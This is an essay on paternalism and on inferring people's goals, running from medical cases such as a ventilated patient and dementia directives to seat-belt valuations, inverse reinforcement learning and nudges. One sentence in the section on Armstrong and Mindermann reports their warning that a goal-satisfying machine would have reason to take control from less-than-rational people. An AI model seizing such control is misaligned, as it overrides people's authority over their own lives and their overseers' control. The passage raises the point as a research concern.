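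Suppose a sculptor who is late for dinner decides to finish cutting a block of stone without her goggles. Saving two minutes means almost nothing to her, but her work depends on her eyes. A colleague who switches off the saw until she puts the goggles on does little damage to anything she values. The same argument doesn't justify stopping the mountain guide, because although he could lose everything on his expedition, his desire to go comes from his oldest project.

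Pope includes a similar idea in his defence of hard paternalism. One of his seven conditions is that the person has either a low interest in being free to do the particular thing or a high interest that is irrational. The first alternative is close to Kleinig's idea. The second goes further because it allows interference with something the person cares about a great deal.

Joel Feinberg rejected this way of measuring interference. In *Harm to Self* (1986), as Pope recounts, he argued that a person's sovereignty over their own life is all or nothing, so interfering with a trivial choice is never trivial. He later conceded that paternalistic reasons always carry some weight, though rarely enough to justify interference. Kleinig's argument is a good answer to someone who complains that interference damaged what they are, but a weaker one to the sculptor if she says that the decision about the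 goggles was hers.

It can also be hard to tell which desires rank low. A sudden desire may serve a goal the person has held for decades. Some people, as Begon noted, prize acting on impulse, and their wish to live that way outlasts each impulse. A friend who blocked each impulse for the sake of something more lasting would end up defeating one of the person's deepest goals.

Willingness to take risks raises the same problem. Davies describes a motorcyclist who accepts everything her critic says about head injuries and helmets, but rides without a helmet because she thinks the chance of an injury is small enough. They disagree only about how much risk the ride is worth, and her view on that may be as settled as anything else about her.

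Kleinig's argument still holds against this objection, but in a narrower form. Few people who love spontaneity love it in everything. A woman who books flights on a whim may be very careful about her pension, and her past regrets would show where her taste for impulse ends. The sculptor is merely in a hurry, rather than acting out of a love of spontaneity. But a critic has to know where acting on a whim ranks among a person's goals before calling any particular whim unimportant, and a stranger seldom knows this.

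### True selves and ideal selves

Kleinig's lasting projects resemble what Ben-Moshe calls a person's true self. On his account, people tend to have a fairly stable and coherent core of judgements about what matters. A judgement belongs to the core if the person holds it strongly and it is central to the rest of what they value. Living by these judgements is an important good for the person, and sometimes life may not be worth living if they cannot do so.

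The ideal self is the present self with certain improvements. It might imagine more fully what each option would be like, an idea Ben-Moshe takes from the philosopher David Lewis, or its judgements might fit together better, as in Street's test of coherence. These improvements are much smaller than the ones Railton gives his adviser, and they leave room for people to differ, since two people could each become more coherent and still want different things.

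A person's true self and ideal self can want different things. The mountain guide's true self probably wants to climb, but his ideal self might want to stay at home if he pictured his daughter at ten, asking what her father had been like.

They also call for different evidence. Evidence about a true self mostly comes from the past, and in Mr. R.'s case it is the conversation with his wife. Evidence about an ideal self concerns what the person would come to think. If Mr. R. wants both to die now and to see his son marry next year, the clash is evidence of this kind, but the intern can't tell from it which wish he would give up. He could make his wishes coherent by agreeing to wait for the wedding or by deciding that he can bear to miss it. Ben-Moshe admits that nobody can be certain that a patient's later judgements will be more coherent, or that his earlier ones reveal who he is.

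An appeal to the true self can also count against a choice to stay alive. Ben-Moshe considers a Jehovah's Witness who suddenly agrees to a blood transfusion. Because the decision is so out of character, he thinks there is some reason to ask whether it is fully autonomous. A doctor who questions Mr. R.'s refusal on these grounds should therefore be ready to question the Witness's consent. If she raises the true self only when a patient wants to die, she is applying an external standard, the value of life.

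Ben-Moshe also warns that people who interfere may read their own values into someone else's true self. Psychologists have studied this risk in experiments. The patient may never have had a settled view about the decision, or may have changed it. Two years ago Mr. R. was imagining paralysis, and he may have imagined it inaccurately.

### Whether the person could come to agree

A patient might ask why he should object less to being ruled by his ideal self than by a stranger. Ben-Moshe answers that it depends on whether the patient could come to recognise the ideal self's authority.

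This gives him two distinctions between internal and external paternalism. The first is the familiar one between an internal standard, which comes from the person's true or ideal self, and an external one. On the second, interference is internal if the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating from what they think now. It is external if they could never accept the standard, or could do so only after a nonrational conversion or a blow to the head.

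A person might pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose an injury changed someone so deeply that no amount of thought could reconnect him with his former values. Those values might still make up his true self, but they would feel as foreign to him as anyone else's. Ben-Moshe thinks interference in such a case needs caution, and that interference is easiest to justify when it is internal in both senses.

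The word "could" matters because Mr. R. may be too taken up with what has happened to him to think his way back to his family now. If he could do it at once, a conversation would be enough and nobody would need to refuse his request. The intern's claim is about what he would accept after deliberating, so the interference has to leave him able to deliberate. Declining to disconnect the ventilator does that, but keeping him heavily sedated for a month would not. Ben-Moshe does allow minor interference with a person's reasoning in some cases, as long as it leaves them able to recognise the standard.

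The claim also holds only for a limited time. Once Mr. R. has talked his situation through at length and still prefers to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should concede. Continuing to insist on a truer Mr. R. would then be a mistake or "mere bluff". Ben-Moshe doesn't specify a number of weeks, because the right moment to concede depends on the patient's psychology and the situation.

Without some limit, doctors could treat every refusal as proof that the patient needs more time. They could guard against this by deciding beforehand what would count as thinking the decision through, such as several conversations with his wife present and a meeting with someone who lives on a ventilator. If he did all this and repeated his request, they would have no grounds left for saying that he could still change his mind.

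### Dementia and earlier wishes

The best-known debate about which of a person's goals still count concerns people with dementia, many of whom, unlike Mr. R., can no longer deliberate.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks why we respect choices that we think are bad for the chooser. (Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on paternalism, is a different person.) Ronald Dworkin finds it inadequate to answer that people generally know their own interests best, because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them. Smokers who wish they didn't smoke may keep smoking, and a patient may refuse treatment so that someone else can have it.

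Ronald Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view. On this view, autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, whether or not the result is good for them. It protects everyone who has the capacity to do this, including people who waste it by acting on whim or out of weakness. Kleinig also appeals to integrity, but he uses it to justify interfering with low-ranked desires, while Dworkin uses it to protect a competent person's choices whatever their rank.

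On his view, people with serious dementia have lost this general capacity, so respect for autonomy gives us no reason to follow their present choices. It still gives us reason to follow the decisions they made earlier about their own dementia, because people who want to shape their whole lives will care how those lives end. He calls this precedent autonomy.

He defends it with three versions of a case in which a Jehovah's Witness has signed a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it.

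- He needs blood, and while still competent he pleads for it. The doctors should give it to him, because the plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy.
- The accident has temporarily deranged him, and he pleads for blood. The doctors should refuse if he would recover and be appalled at having received it.
- He is competent and pleads for blood, but everyone is sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. The doctors should still give it to him.

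The third version shows that later regret does not explain the second. What matters is whether the patient changed his mind while he was in charge of his life. Ben-Moshe finds some reason to doubt a Witness's sudden consent, but Ronald Dworkin, discussing nearly the same patient, would act on the consent. If the man will bleed to death while his doctors explore who he really is, Ronald Dworkin's answer is much safer.

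Ronald Dworkin accepts that his view has harsh results. If a woman signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment in dementia, and now has dementia and pleads to live, he holds that respecting her autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. They might have humane reasons to treat her anyway, but doing so would violate her autonomy. The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin later asked readers to imagine that she had signed such a document. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thought that ignoring it would be the greater cruelty, because it would compromise her autonomy and dignity.

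Dresser (1986), in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, takes the opposite side. She argues that people decide how they want to die according to the abilities and activities that make their lives worth living at the time. Illness and injury change what people care about. A competent patient can respond by making a new decision, but an incompetent patient cannot, and her advance directive may now work against her. She can no longer value having made her own choice, so she gains nothing when others honour it and may suffer for it. Dresser would base the decision on the patient's present interests, such as comfort, company and the activities she enjoys.

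Dresser adds a more radical argument from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit held that people are connected to their own future by links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and that this connection is a matter of degree. If few of these links remain, it is unclear why the earlier person should decide the later one's fate any more than a stranger should. Ronald Dworkin thinks that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if that were wrong.

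Parfit's own example can be used to argue for or against holding a person to his earlier ideals. A young Russian socialist, who will inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from the promise. Dresser asks why a promise to someone who no longer exists should bind her against the interests of the husband she has now.

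Dresser and Ronald Dworkin agree about cases where there is no clear evidence that the patient decided the matter earlier. In *In re Spring*, a Massachusetts court allowed doctors to stop dialysis for a senile man of seventy-eight because his wife and son said he would have wanted this. Dresser points out that the court had no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and that nurses reportedly heard him say he wanted to live. Dworkin requires that the patient actually made a past decision about his present situation. He doesn't accept the argument that refusing treatment would fit the patient's former way of life, because he sees autonomy as a right to shape one's own life, which other people cannot exercise for the patient by working out what would suit his character.

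Later work narrows the disagreement. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Ronald Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, which are interests in what makes a life go well rather than in what is merely pleasant. She also questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. If some patients still value things in this fuller sense, the conflict is between two sets of values, and Ronald Dworkin's argument for favouring the earlier set no longer applies. His argument is strongest for patients who can form no values at all, but those patients may also be unable to plead for anything.

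### Predictable changes of outlook

Dementia brings a person's earlier goals into conflict with their present ones. Present goals can also conflict with goals the person doesn't have yet. Davies uses the term "evaluative shift" for a large change in what someone values, and argues that the prospect of such a shift can justify paternalism without assuming that the person is irrational or mistaken now.

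His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Paul Bou-Habib, is a person who cares far more about her youth than about her old age. She saves nothing and neglects her health. She may foresee that she will later reject her present values, and think that living by them now is worth the regret. In old age she does reject them. A gambler who loses can regret the loss and still think the bet was sensible, but this woman now thinks she was wrong about what matters.

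Davies considers three common objections to paternalism and argues that each loses much of its force here.

The first is that it is arrogant to think one knows a person's values better than they do. The young woman has special insight into what she values now, but not into what she will value at seventy, which people who have watched others grow old may predict better than she can. If she says that her later outlook will be a mistake, she is dismissing someone else's sincere values, as paternalists do.

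The second objection is that people live better when they live by their own values. But this woman's values will change, and if only her earlier values count, she will be too poor and ill at seventy to live by her later ones.

The third is that interference is disrespectful because it treats a person's judgement as defective. Davies replies that the young woman's judgement may be sound. She will make two conflicting judgements in her life, and he would give some weight to both.

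None of this explains why others should act early, since they could wait and help her when she is old. All else equal, Davies would prefer this later rescue because it is not paternalistic. But rescue is often far more expensive, and he thinks other people may choose the cheaper of two permissible options, such as withholding part of her earnings until she retires.

We can rarely be certain that someone's values will shift, so Davies extends the argument to serious risks of one, but not to everything people come to dislike. Even if Jane one day finds her tattoo crass, it won't stop her from living by her new values, and many people remain fond of their tattoos. Davies leaves open how likely the shift must be and how bad the result must be.

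Davies's argument gives past goals much less weight than future ones. A reviewer asked him about someone who once wanted a future intervention but opposes it when the time comes. Davies agrees that the earlier wish gives nobody a reason to intervene, because all the burdens and benefits now fall on a person who no longer has that wish.

### Distant future selves as other people

Davies assumes that the young woman and the old woman are the same person. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, draws on Parfit to argue that a distant future self is, to some degree, like someone else. Parfit held that it is wrong to treat one's future self in ways it would be wrong to treat another person. His example was a boy who starts smoking and brings great suffering on himself fifty years later. If his older self is like another person in this way,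 even Mill's principle, which allows compulsion only to prevent harm to others, might permit someone to stop him.

Wilkinson, a doctor and ethicist, discusses three patients who all have capacity. James, who is in his late fifties and in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip. Jenny, whose baby is lying across the womb, plans to give birth at home without professional help. John was briefly infatuated in his twenties with a novel about a man who lives by rolling dice, and he signed a refusal of resuscitation on the roll of a die. He gave up the dice long ago but never revisited the document. He is now fifty and has collapsed at a party.

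Wilkinson then supposes that John had signed nothing, and that his husband rolled a die and told the guests not to call an ambulance. The guests should ignore the husband. Wilkinson asks why the answer should be so different when John himself rolled the die decades earlier.

The comparison is strongest for John, who has little in common with the young man who signed. It is weakest for James, because the man who might fall ill next month is almost exactly the man refusing the vaccine. Jenny's case falls in between, because the harm would come soon, but becoming a parent or losing a child can transform what a person values.

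On Wilkinson's account, the harm matters more when it falls on a more distant self, which may seem odd. His explanation is that the moral reason to prevent the harm stays the same, while the person's self-interested reasons weaken as the psychological links do. He would therefore let the person's own view of their interests prevail when the harm is close, but give that view less weight against the moral reason when the harm is distant. This relies on Parfit's later claim that we can compare the two kinds of reason, at least roughly.

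Nobody would force a man to give part of his liver to his dying brother, even to save the brother's life. Wilkinson therefore proposes a limit: others should stop people from doing something to their distant future selves only if it would be justified to stop them from doing it to someone else. This rules out a forced caesarean for Jenny. It might allow a mandatory vaccine against a cancer that would appear decades later, or let doctors decline a requested treatment that would harm the patient's much later self. Wilkinson also suggests that advance refusals not reviewed for a certain number of years should stop being binding and become evidence of what the patient used to think.

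The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies. One of them, *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?* (Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein, 2023), raises the problem of people who knowingly give up their own later interests. A nurse might accept lasting lung damage to work through an epidemic. We would stop her from damaging a stranger's lungs for the same cause, so Wilkinson's principle seems to count against her sacrifice too, if her later self is distant enough. But most people would say that she is entitled to risk her own lungs.

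A related objection is that people own all their successive selves, so the future is theirs to shape. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* uses Parfit's idea to criticise another theory of what is wrong with paternalism. It replies that the objection leaves unclear which self is the owner. A person chooses at a particular time, and it is hard to see why the self at that time should own the others. But Wilkinson himself relies on a strong connection between the selves. He argues that a choice that helped to make the later Jenny who she is could still have harmed her, because physical and psychological continuity links her to the earlier Jenny. The same continuity gives the nurse a claim over her own lungs that she does not have over a stranger's.

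Braun (2023) states her criticism in her title, *Identity-relative paternalism fails to achieve its apparent goal*. Wilkinson's own cases lend it some support. His final principle supports treating only one of his three patients, John, against a recorded refusal, and the principle is hardly necessary in his case. John abandoned the dice decades ago, so ordinary evidence that he has changed his mind would justify calling the ambulance. Other commentators objected that existing principles already lead to the same conclusions, or that nobody can predict personal change well enough to use the new principle.

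Auckland (2023) writes in *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* that Mill's ban on compelling people for their own good has become "almost axiomatic" in bioethics. One common way to defend paternalism is to deny that autonomy matters so much. Wilkinson avoids that dispute by changing what counts as harm to others. This argument will persuade only people who accept Parfit's view of identity, whereas Davies's argument relies on the familiar fact that people's values change.

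### Mr. R. then, now and later

These views help the intern less than she might hope. Kleinig's argument works only if the desire ranks low, and a wish to die rather than live paralysed is unlikely to rank low, even if it later passes. Ronald Dworkin would have given Mr. R.'s earlier statement great weight if the accident had left him permanently incompetent, provided the statement amounted to a decision about his treatment. But Mr. R. has capacity, so on Dworkin's view his new request cancels the earlier statement, however badly the request fits the rest of his life. Dresser's reasoning leads to the same result, because she expects serious injury to change what people want and thinks a competent patient can take that change into account when he decides.

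Davies treats the old conversation only as evidence about the future. If men in Mr. R.'s position usually come to value their lives again, that counts against letting him die now. Davies applies similar reasoning to a suicidal teenager who will probably recover. But the main argument depends on a later person who suffers for the earlier one's choice, and if Mr. R. dies, there will be no later Mr. R. to suffer. The argument therefore fits fatal choices much less well than ruinous ones that people survive.

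Wilkinson calls this consequence of his theory a potential paradox. His principle may be more permissive of choices that kill quickly than of choices that leave a person alive but damaged. Under it, the intern would have more reason to object if Mr. R. refused the care that prevents pressure sores, and so faced years of infections, than if he asked to die today. Wilkinson accepts that the principle would not support a ban on assisted suicide, even when a doctor believes the patient's future life would be worth living.

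Only Ben-Moshe's account of the true self lets the earlier statement count directly against a competent man's request, and only while Mr. R. could still return to it by thinking it through. The intern would do better to ask what he wants now. If he says today that he longs to see his son marry, she can point to a goal he still holds, without having to show that his past or future self should take priority over his present one.

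## Testing a choice against the goals, and whether conflict can be proved from outside

Even if Mr. R. tells the intern today that he longs to see his son marry, she still has to show that dying now conflicts with his goals on balance, and he may have a stronger goal that he hasn't mentioned. This problem is easier to study with seat belts than with ventilators, because a driver faces the same choice thousands of times and we can put rough prices on what he gains and loses.

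### Dworkin's driver

In the early essay that discusses the motorcyclist, Gerald Dworkin also describes a man who knows how likely he is to be injured without a seat belt and how serious the injuries can be, but insists that the bother of fastening the belt outweighs the risk. The man isn't trying to hurt himself, has no taste for danger, and has an average person's plans and commitments. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational and expects that we could find an inconsistency in the man's calculations.

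Dworkin gives no figures, but invented ones show what the inconsistency might look like. Suppose that fastening the belt takes six seconds and that the driver values his time at $20 an hour, so each use costs him 3.3 cents. Suppose also that the belt cuts his risk of dying on a typical trip by 1 in 10 million. If time is the only cost, refusing makes sense only if he values his survival at less than 3.3 cents times 10 million, or about $333,000. (This is the rate at which he trades money against small risks of death. It isn't a price at which he would agree to die.)

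The same man pays $50 a year to have his gas boiler serviced, only because the service cuts his yearly risk of carbon monoxide poisoning by 1 in 100,000. This implies he values his survival at $5 million at least. If he makes 1,000 trips a year, wearing the belt would take up 100 minutes of his time, worth about $33. That is less than he spends on the boiler service, and the belt would protect him ten times as much.

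A strong enough dislike of the belt could remove this apparent inconsistency, which is the kind Dworkin predicted. If the driver values his survival at $5 million, the belt's protection is worth 50 cents a trip, or about 47 cents after subtracting 3.3 cents for his time. If he would pay more than that per trip to avoid the strap across his chest, refusing the belt suits his goals. He may never have mentioned the dislike because nobody asked, or because it sounds childish. A false belief would also explain his behaviour. If he thought the belt cut his risk by less than 1 in 150 million, the six seconds alone would outweigh its protection. Dworkin's man knows the statistics, but Dworkin also thinks people can know such figures without really feeling their force.

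Even a real inconsistency would not show that the refusal is the mistake. Someone who values his survival at $300,000 has good reason to leave the belt off, and his mistake is paying $50 for a boiler service worth $3 to him. A critic of the refusal needs some reason to think that the boiler payment, rather than the refusal, reflects what the driver really cares about.

Dworkin contrasts this man with himself. Dworkin also neglects his seat belt, but he weighs the inconvenience much as everyone else does and then ignores the result. He thinks paternalism is easier to defend in his own case, because nobody would be imposing a good on him that he rejects. Someone who saw both men drive off without seat belts could not tell from that which one had the unusual values.

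### Why an outsider can always be answered

The driver's hidden dislike illustrates a general objection to saying that someone's choice defeats their own goals:

1. Any choice fits some possible set of goals.
2. To prove that a choice conflicts with a person's goals, an outsider must rule out every set of goals that fits the choice.
3. Only the person has full access to their own goals.
4. So the outsider can never rule out all of these sets, and can never prove the conflict.

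Step 1 is hard to deny. If a man burns his savings, he may want to be free of money, or to see what burning banknotes look like. Step 3 is an exaggeration because, as Williams pointed out, people can be unaware of their own motives. A wife may notice before her husband does that he dreads retiring. But the objection requires only that a person knows some things about their goals that others don't, and the driver's dislike of the strap could easily be one of them.

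Step 2 is more questionable because it demands certainty. Few people could convict a burglar, diagnose a migraine or apologise to a friend if they first had to rule out every other explanation of what someone was thinking or feeling.

The objection also applies to people who defend the choice. A friend who says that going without a seat belt suits the driver's goals can't prove it either, since the driver might want very much to live and just never get round to buckling up. So an outsider can't conclude from the objection that the choice is reasonable.

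### Splitting behaviour into goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated the objection mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, but their argument applies to any observer.

They describe a person using three mathematical objects. A policy, written π, lists what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, scores how well each action in each situation serves the person's goals. A planner, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning skill and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

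Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since we can always define a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So even all of a person's behaviour is compatible with any goals, as long as we are free to choose what mistakes the person makes.

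Some of the resulting splits between goals and errors are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and Dworkin's driver can illustrate three of them:

- He has no goals. His planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted, so he leaves the belt off and services the boiler for the sake of nothing.
- He is perfectly rational. His only goal in each situation is to do exactly what he does, so every action scores 1, anything else would have scored 0, and he never makes a mistake.
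- He is perfectly irrational. Whatever he does scores −1, anything else would have scored 0, and he picks the worst action every time.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not let an observer exclude the three degenerate splits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Applying a split's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the degenerate splits, so they are about as simple as a split can be. This holds for programming languages in which basic operations are short to express, since a contrived language could make any chosen split the simplest.

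Favouring simpler accounts also doesn't help us distinguish a sensible account of someone from its reverse. Suppose one account says that the driver wants to live and neglects his seat belt out of habit. If we reverse both his goals and how he reasons about achieving them, we get a man who wants to die but whose reasoning reliably works against that goal. The two accounts predict the same behaviour and are about equally complex. Using a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time does not solve the problem.

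Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible splits are more complex than degenerate ones, and they offer evidence but no proof. In one experiment they cite, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a bidder would have to get the size of each such effect right, which takes a lot of information. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, and centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple formula. The rest of the argument does not depend on the conjecture, because even if sensible splits were equally simple, simplicity would not favour them.

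A helper can't easily avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about a helper who knows nothing about the person's goals. Whatever this helper does, there is some possible set of goals under which the result falls short of the best available by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that could not have come from observation alone. For example, we assume that a man who yelps when he hits his thumb did not want to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

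Looking inside a person's reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could see that she was counting cards, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know that the process in her head was counting cards.

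For a human Alice, as they add in a footnote, we could watch what she does when she already knows Bob's hand. This works because we assume that she wants roughly the same things from one hand to the next and isn't reliably self-defeating. Most people would readily grant both assumptions. The theorem establishes that an observer has to make some assumptions of this kind, so the intern is in no worse a position than anyone else who tells a person that they don't really want something.

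The same difficulty arises in distinguishing help from manipulation. An advertisement that gets a man to buy something may have told him about a product that serves his goals, or it may have pushed him to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides a person's goals when it puts them in a situation where they do badly by those goals, but applying this definition requires separating the person's goals from their failures to act on them. They also warn that a machine that cared only about how well a person's goals were satisfied would have a reason to take control from anyone who was less than fully rational. Their formalism does not yet account for a person's interest in running their own life.

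### Known goals and staged failures

Later researchers have looked for true assumptions that are still strong enough to recover a person's goals. Much of their work concerns how far a wrong assumption distorts the inferred goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate, which showed that an observer with the wrong model of how someone makes decisions will almost always infer the wrong goals. It also cites a 2023 finding by Hong and colleagues that, where actions can vary continuously, tiny errors in the model can produce enormous errors in the inferred goals. However, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Chan and colleagues that modelling someone's systematic irrationality can reveal their goals better than assuming they are rational.

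These results apply to the driver. A friend who assumes he is careless about small risks will read the unfastened belt as a lapse, and one who assumes he is careful will read it as a sign of discomfort. Each will be confident in a conclusion that came mostly from the assumption.

Schwarzer and colleagues try to avoid assuming any model of decision-making. They collect examples of behaviour from tasks with known goals and train a system to infer goals from behaviour. The system came close to the best possible score on an existing test with flawed demonstrations. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method works only if the new behaviour comes from the same kind of source as the examples.

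A nurse with thirty years on a spinal ward does something similar when she says that patients who talk like Mr. R. usually turn out to be frightened. But nobody knew those patients' deep goals for certain. She knows only what they said and did later, and she has to assume that this reveals what they had wanted all along.

Economists have met the same problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), work going back to the 1990s shows that a person's choices alone are not enough to determine their goals, their beliefs about the consequences and how heavily they discount the future. An economist who can take one of these for granted may be able to estimate another. For example, if we assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, we can infer what she believes about her chances from her choice of serves. Similarly, we can infer how much the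 driver values his survival from his choices about the belt and boiler only if we know what he thinks the risks are.

A person's way of choosing may also change while others watch. Most methods treat it as fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with someone who is still learning what works. Mr. R. has been paralysed for a few days, so his choices may reflect very early guesses about what living with paralysis is like.

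In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer could do better by changing what happens to the person. They model the person as a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the results. A biased gambler misperceives some results, and the observer sees only which machines the gambler plays.

If the bias is fixed, an observer cannot detect it from the person's choices alone. Suppose a gambler sees every win correctly but mistakes a quarter of his losses for wins. A machine that pays out 40 per cent of the time will seem to him to pay out 55 per cent of the time, since a quarter of the 60 per cent of losses adds 15 points. He will behave exactly like an unbiased gambler at a machine that really pays out 55 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every machine in the room. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method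 based only on his choices can beat a coin toss at telling the two gamblers apart, however long the observer watches.

Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias depends on what the gambler already believes. A gambler who is nearly sure that a machine is good explains away almost every loss, and may go on playing a poor machine forever. The observer can test for this by rigging the machine to lose many times in a row. The biased gambler will keep playing after an unbiased one would have given up. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the gambler starts out confident enough, the observer can identify the bias with as little error as they want by making the losing streak long enough. The test can fail for fixed biases, because a gambler who overlooks some wins but sees every loss correctly will react to the streak just as an unbiased gambler does. Nobody has yet settled whether an observer could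 detect confirmation bias just by watching, without rigging the machine.

Their model assumes that the gambler wants to win and tests for errors against that goal. It still suggests a way to investigate some real choices. If Mr. R. wants to die because he is sure that nobody on a ventilator can enjoy anything, a good afternoon with his children is evidence against that belief. If he dismisses that afternoon and the next five, something may be wrong with how he takes in evidence. But he may equally have enjoyed each afternoon and still not think that such afternoons are enough. Staging bad experiences to see how a patient reacts, as the observer does with the slot machine, would be indefensible.

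### "As judged by themselves"

In economics, the dispute about proving conflict has practical consequences, because governments have based policies on the idea that people often fail to get what they want. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", which are changes to how options are presented so that people tend to choose better ones, without taking any options away. Their stock example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein think she may as well put the fruit there. They say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

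The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that the state may forbid some choices outright, such as buying cigarettes, when people choose poor means to their own ends. Economists and philosophers often call this "means paternalism", which is the same as "weak paternalism". Conly accepts that people's preferences can be vague and changeable, but she thinks the vagueness mostly affects means, and that people generally know what ends they want.

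Both proposals require someone to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein describe mistaken decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls removing such mistakes "preference purification".

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there is often nothing for the process to find. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether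 $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, just as we couldn't tell which of the driver's two valuations was wrong.

To test Thaler and Sunstein's standard, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is there. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his arteries, but there may be no calculation that weighs such different things against each other. If there isn't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever food catches his eye, and his choices will depend on the display just as Joe's do.

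Infante and colleagues conclude that the economists they criticise picture a human being as an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that keeps interfering. No known psychology supports this picture. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, but slow thinking appears to have evolved to assist fast thinking, and we have no reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

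If Infante and colleagues are right, people haven't settled some of their goals, a possibility that the unprovability objection leaves out. The objection is only that the driver's goals are hidden from outsiders. Mr. R. may not have decided whether he prefers a quick death to years on a ventilator, and if he hasn't, the intern has no way to discover his preference.

They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When several companies sell the same electricity, a household that chooses a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because people want to pay less for the same thing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the economist Douglas Bernheim (2016) counts a choice as a mistake only when the person misunderstands how the options lead to outcomes and would consistently choose differently without the misunderstanding. The man who drinks petrol thinking it is gin easily meets this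 test.

Dworkin's driver falls somewhere in between. Unlike Joe, he is choosing between a few seconds and a chance of death, which most people can rank without much trouble. But he decides one trip at a time, and the risk of any one trip is negligible. Over fifty years and 50,000 trips, refusing the belt saves him about 83 hours and adds 1 in 200 to his chance of dying on the road. If he has never added this up, he has misunderstood what his habit leads to, even though he knows the risk of each trip. A friend can do the sum for him and see whether he changes his mind.

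Hausman questioned three of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticisms: that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. He had long been more doubtful about nudges than Thaler and Sunstein, because he thinks nudges can reduce people's control over their own choices.

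Another reply drops the inner agent but keeps the idea of a mistake. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, as in Street's test of coherence. It argues that structural rationality can make sense of preference purification. On this view, we can criticise the driver's valuations of $333,000 and $5 million as incoherent without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. But coherence alone doesn't determine which valuation he should give up.

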